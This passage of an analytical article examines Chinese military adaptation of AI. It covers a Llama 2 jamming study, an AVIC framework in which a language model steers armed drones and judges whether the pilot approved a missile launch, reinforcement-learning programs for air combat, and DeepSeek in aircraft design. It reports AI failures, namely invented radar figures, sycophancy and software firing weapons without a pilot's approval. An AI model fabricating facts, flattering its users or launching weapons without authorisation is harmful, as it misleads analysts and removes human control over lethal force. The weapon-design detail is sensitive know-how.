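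Cheung argues that restrictions like Meta's are "paper tigers" because nobody can enforce them against the PLA. The jamming study supports this. The researchers published it in a Chinese journal under their own names, and Meta responded to Reuters by citing its policy. A licence has some force against a company that sells products in America and can be sued there, but AVIC is already on several American blacklists and has much less to lose.

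Cheung also says the adapted models are improving China's national defence, but the jamming study is poor evidence for that because its known result is a score in a simulator. Cheung calls for stronger oversight, but while a government could stop a company from releasing its next model, it could not recall copies of Llama 2 that Chinese laboratories had already downloaded.

Meta's position became harder to defend on 4 November 2024, three days after the Reuters report, when it announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama. The old ban still applied to the PLA, but Meta was now promoting its models as useful for national security while anyone in China could download the same weights. Llama 3.1 had been public since July, and Meta had advertised it as a rival to the best closed models. Even if "irrelevant" was a fair description of Llama 2 by then, it hardly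 applied to the newer versions.

Two years later Meta's point looks stronger because Chinese laboratories no longer need an American model, though its spokesperson did not give that reason. By December 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese. Recorded Future, a threat-intelligence company, judged in 2025 that the PLA and the defence industry had "very likely" built intelligence tools on Chinese models, such as DeepSeek's and Alibaba's, and on foreign ones, including Meta's. It also thought that the PLA had rapidly adopted DeepSeek early that year. AVIC's Shenyang institute was studying DeepSeek for design work by May, according to SOFX's *China Uses DeepSeek AI to Advance Warplane Development, Says Report* (2025).

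None of this proves that Llama 2 was irrelevant in 2024. The researchers chose it, so it was at least convenient, and a free model may have saved them months. To test whether a Chinese model of the time could have given them the same benefits, someone could repeat the study with the same simulator and scoring rule, but replace Llama 2 with a Chinese model from early 2024. If the reward rose by a similar amount, Meta's release made little difference to this research. A much smaller gain would support Cheung's concern about American models, but it wouldn't show whether the jamming worked against a real radar.

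## Other AVIC research: plain-language orders, air combat and aircraft design

Accounts of the Llama 2 study disagree about what the language model did. A paper from the month before explains its language model's role much more clearly, although it concerns drones that accompany a fighter, not jamming. *Manned and Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Cooperative Combat Framework* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes software that lets a fighter pilot direct armed drones in ordinary language, which the team tested in a simulator. They presented the paper in September 2024 at the congress of the International Council of the Aeronautical Sciences (ICAS). Five of the six authors came from Beihang University in Beijing, and the sixth, Shaowei Li, came from Chengdu Aircraft Industry Group, the AVIC company that builds the J-20.

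### From a written order to the control surfaces

A fighter pilot has little attention to spare for flying drones. Carrying a drone operator in the fighter would help, but Shi and colleagues point out that this makes the fighter bigger, heavier and less agile. They want the pilot to give each drone a task and leave the flying to software.

One example is the order "Aircraft 1 search for targets in the direction of 30 degrees". When a drone receives it, a program puts the order into a standard question, which gives the drone's number and asks the language model whether that drone has to act. The model may answer only 1 for yes or 0 for no. On Aircraft 2 the answer should be 0, and nothing more happens. On Aircraft 1 the program then asks which behaviour best matches the order, from a numbered list that engineers loaded before take-off. The model again answers only with a number.

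The version tested had eight behaviours: flying in formation, breaking away from a target, searching, launching a missile, guiding it, taking over the guidance of another aircraft's missile, evading a missile and avoiding a collision. The model can only choose from these eight, though it can choose the wrong one. Its answer leaves out the direction given in the order, 30 degrees. Other software presumably copies that from the order, though the paper does not explain how.

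In a search, the drone turns to the ordered direction, climbs to 8,000 metres, switches on its radar and flies level at Mach 0.85 until it finds a new target. The program queries the language model to decide when each step is finished. In the paper's example, the drone has climbed to 5,000 metres. The prompt gives the 3,000-metre difference from the target height and asks whether the climb is complete, which requires a difference under 100 metres. This is an odd use of a language model, since one line of ordinary code can compare the two numbers faster and more reliably.

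Ordinary flight-control software does the rest. It turns a tactical action, such as turning towards an enemy, into a basic manoeuvre like a climb or a level turn, and then into a roll angle, a g-load and a speed. A PID controller, a type that engineers have used for about a century, moves the control surfaces and throttle to match. If e is the difference between the wanted roll angle and the actual one, the command is

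command = K₁ · e + K₂ · (e added up over time) + K₃ · (rate of change of e),

where the engineers choose the constants K₁, K₂ and K₃. The K₁ term corrects the present error, the K₂ term removes an error that persists, and the K₃ term limits overshooting.

### What the drone may do without asking

| Behaviour | What starts it | Must the pilot approve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Launching a missile | An order, or a target found during a search | Yes, before the launch |
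| Guiding the missile | The launch | No |
| Searching | An order, or the end of missile guidance | No |
| Evading a missile | A missile warning | No |
| Avoiding a collision | A friendly aircraft within 1,000 metres | No |

Evading missiles and avoiding collisions take priority over everything else. When a missile warning sounds, the drone turns away from the missile and flies straight at full speed until the warning stops, then resumes its earlier task. Every part of this follows a fixed rule, so it is automation.

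The drone acts more independently when searching. If it finds a target and has no other orders waiting, it turns towards the target, locks onto it with radar and requests permission to fire. After guiding the missile, it resumes searching. One search order could start a cycle that runs until the missiles are gone, with the pilot only approving each shot. Shi and colleagues reserve the choice of targets for the pilot, but a pilot in combat may have little time to consider each request.

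The permission check may have a weakness. Asking for permission is one step of the launch behaviour, and it ends when the pilot agrees. The language model judges whether each step has ended, so the design, taken literally, relies on the model to recognize that the pilot said yes. If it wrongly outputs 1 for that step, a missile could launch without the pilot's permission. Shi and colleagues do not describe a separate lock in ordinary software, which would be easy to add and much more dependable.

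### One simulated fight

The test put one crewed fighter and two drones against two crewed fighters, starting about 150 kilometres apart. All five aircraft used a flight model of the American F-16 from JSBSim, an open-source library, but the drones had no afterburner and could not exceed Mach 0.85. The language model was Spark 3.5 Max, from the Chinese company iFlytek. The design places the model on board each drone, but in the test the simulator reached it through an API, an interface for sending questions to a model that runs elsewhere. The test therefore does little to show whether a drone could carry the model.

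Typed commands represented the pilot's orders. The drones first searched 20 degrees to either side of the fighter. When the fighter's radar found both opponents, the pilot ordered each drone to attack one of them. At about 85 kilometres the fighter fired at both, and the drones received permission and fired too. At about 60 kilometres the fighter turned away to safety and left the drones to guide its missiles, and both opponents were hit.

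The drones had a large advantage that had nothing to do with language. From the front, they reflected only a hundredth as much radar energy as the fighters. The simulator calculates detection range as

range = R · σ^(1/4),

where σ is the target's radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly it reflects, and R is the radar's range against a target of 1 square metre. The opponents could detect the fighter at 120 kilometres, but a drone flying straight at them only at 120 × 0.01^(1/4), or about 38 kilometres. They had detected the fighter, but neither drone, when the pilot ordered the attack.

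They were also predictable opponents, firing as soon as a target came within range and turning away whenever they received a missile warning. The drones' data link had no delays or losses, which is optimistic because an enemy would try to jam it.

The simulation stopped while the operator typed and the model answered. This is a fairly minor problem for a search order. With the opponents at Mach 1.2 and the drones at Mach 0.85, the two sides approach each other at roughly 630 metres a second, so they would cover about 3 of the 150 kilometres during a five-second answer. The pause is a bigger problem for the paper's main claim, that plain language reduces the pilot's workload, because the operator had unlimited time to think. Shi and colleagues also did not measure workload.

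They also described only one engagement, without a win rate or a comparison with another way of giving orders, such as a screen with eight buttons. The orders closely followed the wording of the behaviour list, so the test hardly showed whether the model could understand a hurried pilot who phrased things differently. The engagement shows that the parts can work together in a simulator. It is not known whether the J-20 pilots filmed with the GJ-11 give orders in a similar way.

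### Learning when to fire

Other AVIC engineers have helped develop programs that make tactical decisions themselves. *Hierarchical decision algorithm for air combat with hybrid action* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a program trained with reinforcement learning for combat beyond visual range, where aircraft find each other by radar and fire from far away. Three of the authors were at Tsinghua University and two, Jie Zhang and Jie Ren, were at the Chengdu Aircraft Design Institute. Another engineer from the institute, Xu Han, co-wrote *Mastering air combat game with deep reinforcement learning* (Zhu, Kuang and colleagues) with some of the same Tsinghua researchers.

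A program like this has to make several choices at once. Li and colleagues divided the decision into levels, with a separate list of options for each kind of choice. In a hypothetical case with ten manoeuvres, five speeds and a decision to fire or hold, the program would have 17 options to score instead of 100 combinations, and it could apply whatever it learned about firing to every manoeuvre.

Missiles cause another difficulty, because a hit comes long after the decision to fire. Suppose the program acts ten times a second, the missile flies for 60 seconds and γ, the factor that makes later rewards count for less, is 0.99. At launch, the reward for a hit is then worth 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.24 per cent, of its full value, so the program would barely learn that firing was a good decision.

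Li and colleagues dealt with this by adding rewards along the way for good position, weapon launches and handling the threat from enemy weapons. These rewards speed up learning but need balancing, since a program rewarded too much for launching may learn to waste missiles. Jiang, Shi and Zhou, in *UAV Formation Beyond-Visual-Range Air Combat Decision Based on Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, moved the reward for a hit back to the moment of launch. Their program won more than 75 per cent of its simulated fights and used its training data over 55 per cent more efficiently than the baseline method. Shi and Zhou also worked on the ICAS paper.

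Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a newer method in *Air combat joint strategy learning based on a dual-loop framework*. They trained manoeuvring and missile launch in separate steps, and relabelled records of past launches to give the program more useful examples to learn from. The program won more often than programs using other recent methods. Neither this study nor Jiang and colleagues' has a confirmed AVIC author, so their results are better evidence of Chinese research in general than of AVIC's work.

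The study with two AVIC authors has a more modest result. Li and colleagues tested their program against an "expert system", a set of fixed combat rules, and their abstract reports only "some advantages" over it, without a win rate. Even a high win rate would be hard to interpret. A program trained against an opponent that always fires at maximum range could learn to enter that range briefly, draw a missile and turn away, until the opponent had none left. A human pilot would soon recognise the tactic and stop responding to it. Zhang and colleagues partly addressed this problem by also testing against an opponent trained through self-play, in which a program improves by fighting versions of itself.

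In the ICAS design the pilot approves every launch, whereas Zhang and colleagues' program decides when to fire. Li and colleagues' program probably does too, since its reward covers weapon launches. If so, AVIC engineers have worked on software that fires weapons without a pilot's approval, at least in simulation. But Li and colleagues write about air combat in general, and their program could advise the pilot of a crewed fighter.

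### DeepSeek in Shenyang

Language models are easier to use in a design office than on an aircraft because they don't have to fit into a drone or produce an answer within seconds. The best-known example is the work with DeepSeek's model at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, which designed the GJ-11. Its lead designer, Wang Yongqing, discussed the work with Chinese media in 2025.

The English accounts differ on how far this had gone. SOFX reported in-depth research into such models. Defence Connect's *Aviation expert confirms DeepSeek usage to design, review Chinese fighter jets* describes a tool already in use for mundane tasks, quick reviews of finished work and new ideas. Asia Times goes further, reporting that the institute uses it on "complex engineering challenges" as well as to shorten technical reviews. It is much easier to believe that the tool saves engineers time on routine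 work than that it solves hard design problems, but neither claim is supported by measurements, such as the time saved or the errors missed.

All three accounts draw on the South China Morning Post. Pekingnology's *Some Troubled Science Reporting at South China Morning Post* criticizes the newspaper's story about cable-cutting and reviews eight others. But Defence Connect also cites the state-owned Chinanews.com, so Wang's remarks do not depend on one newspaper.

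Secrecy may limit DeepSeek's use in developing a new warplane. China keeps its classified weapons work on networks physically cut off from the internet, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's summary of a May 2026 South China Morning Post report. Language models largely could not be used on these networks, and many experiments remained exploratory and used only non-sensitive material. Engineers could copy an open-weight model onto such a network, but they would still need powerful computers there and permission to give the model secret documents.

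Much of the work of shaping an airframe is also better suited to software other than language models. Asia Times describes a program from the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center, which is not part of AVIC, that balances stealth, aerodynamics and propulsion through numerical optimization, which needs no language model. The program calculates how a small change in each of hundreds of design variables would affect the whole design, then makes the changes that help. The developers demonstrated it on the American X-47B drone.

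### Invented facts about foreign aircraft

In the other Chengdu institute paper on language models, Zhang Xianzhe, an engineer there, warns about their mistakes. The paper was published on 20 June 2026 in *Information Studies: Theory & Application*, a journal run by the state arms maker Norinco, according to MiGFlug's *The J-36’s Designers Have a Warning About AI* (2026). Zhang considers language models useful for searching large amounts of military information and analysing weapons. But they can invent a foreign aircraft's length, payload, speed or combat radius, and give the wrong range or frequency for a radar.

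Such errors matter to a design institute because engineers choose an aircraft's shape, coatings and sensors partly according to the radars it will face. Suppose a model's output gives an enemy radar's detection range for a 1-square-metre target as 120 kilometres, when the true figure is 240. The enemy would detect the finished aircraft at twice the distance its designers expected. In the ICAS simulation's formula, range varies with the fourth root of the radar cross-section, so the designers would have to cut the cross-section to a sixteenth to restore the planned distance.

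*Галлюцинации ИИ добрались до военной авиации* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian account of the warning, lists other possible errors. A model might recommend a material that would crack under repeated loads, plan a mission beyond the aircraft's range, or report military bases and troop movements that do not exist. Ordinary software can catch the impossible mission by comparing the route with the aircraft's range. An invented radar frequency is harder to catch because it may be plausible and the true one is probably secret.

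According to *China alerta que IA pode inventar informações militares com consequências perigosas* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik Brasil, the engineers propose that models draw on trusted military data and searchable knowledge bases, and that the results go through several rounds of checks before anyone uses them. Antipov also suggests asking the models more precise questions.

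With a searchable database, the model can look up a figure instead of producing one from memory, and a person can check the entry it used. The answer can still be wrong if the entry is wrong or out of date. Antipov mentions an example from the paper in which a machine rated a target as a priority when the intelligence about it was outdated, and the strike caused many casualties. Many entries for foreign radars would be estimates, which a model could repeat as if they were measurements.

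Precise questions can be risky if they reveal the answer the analyst expects, because the model may simply agree. Ten days before Zhang's paper appeared, the Chinese military's newspaper, PLA Daily, warned about models that alter facts to match their users' biases (Liu, 2026, *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*). Asking for "the radar's frequency" is less likely to produce a flattering answer than asking the model to confirm a number.

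MiGFlug suspects that the warning comes from someone who has tried to use such a model. That is plausible, but the warning does not prove that the institute relies on one. Antipov points out that the proposed checks would use up much of the time the model saves if specialists had to verify every fact again. They could save some of that time by first checking the figures that matter most to the design, such as the range and frequency of the enemy's radars.
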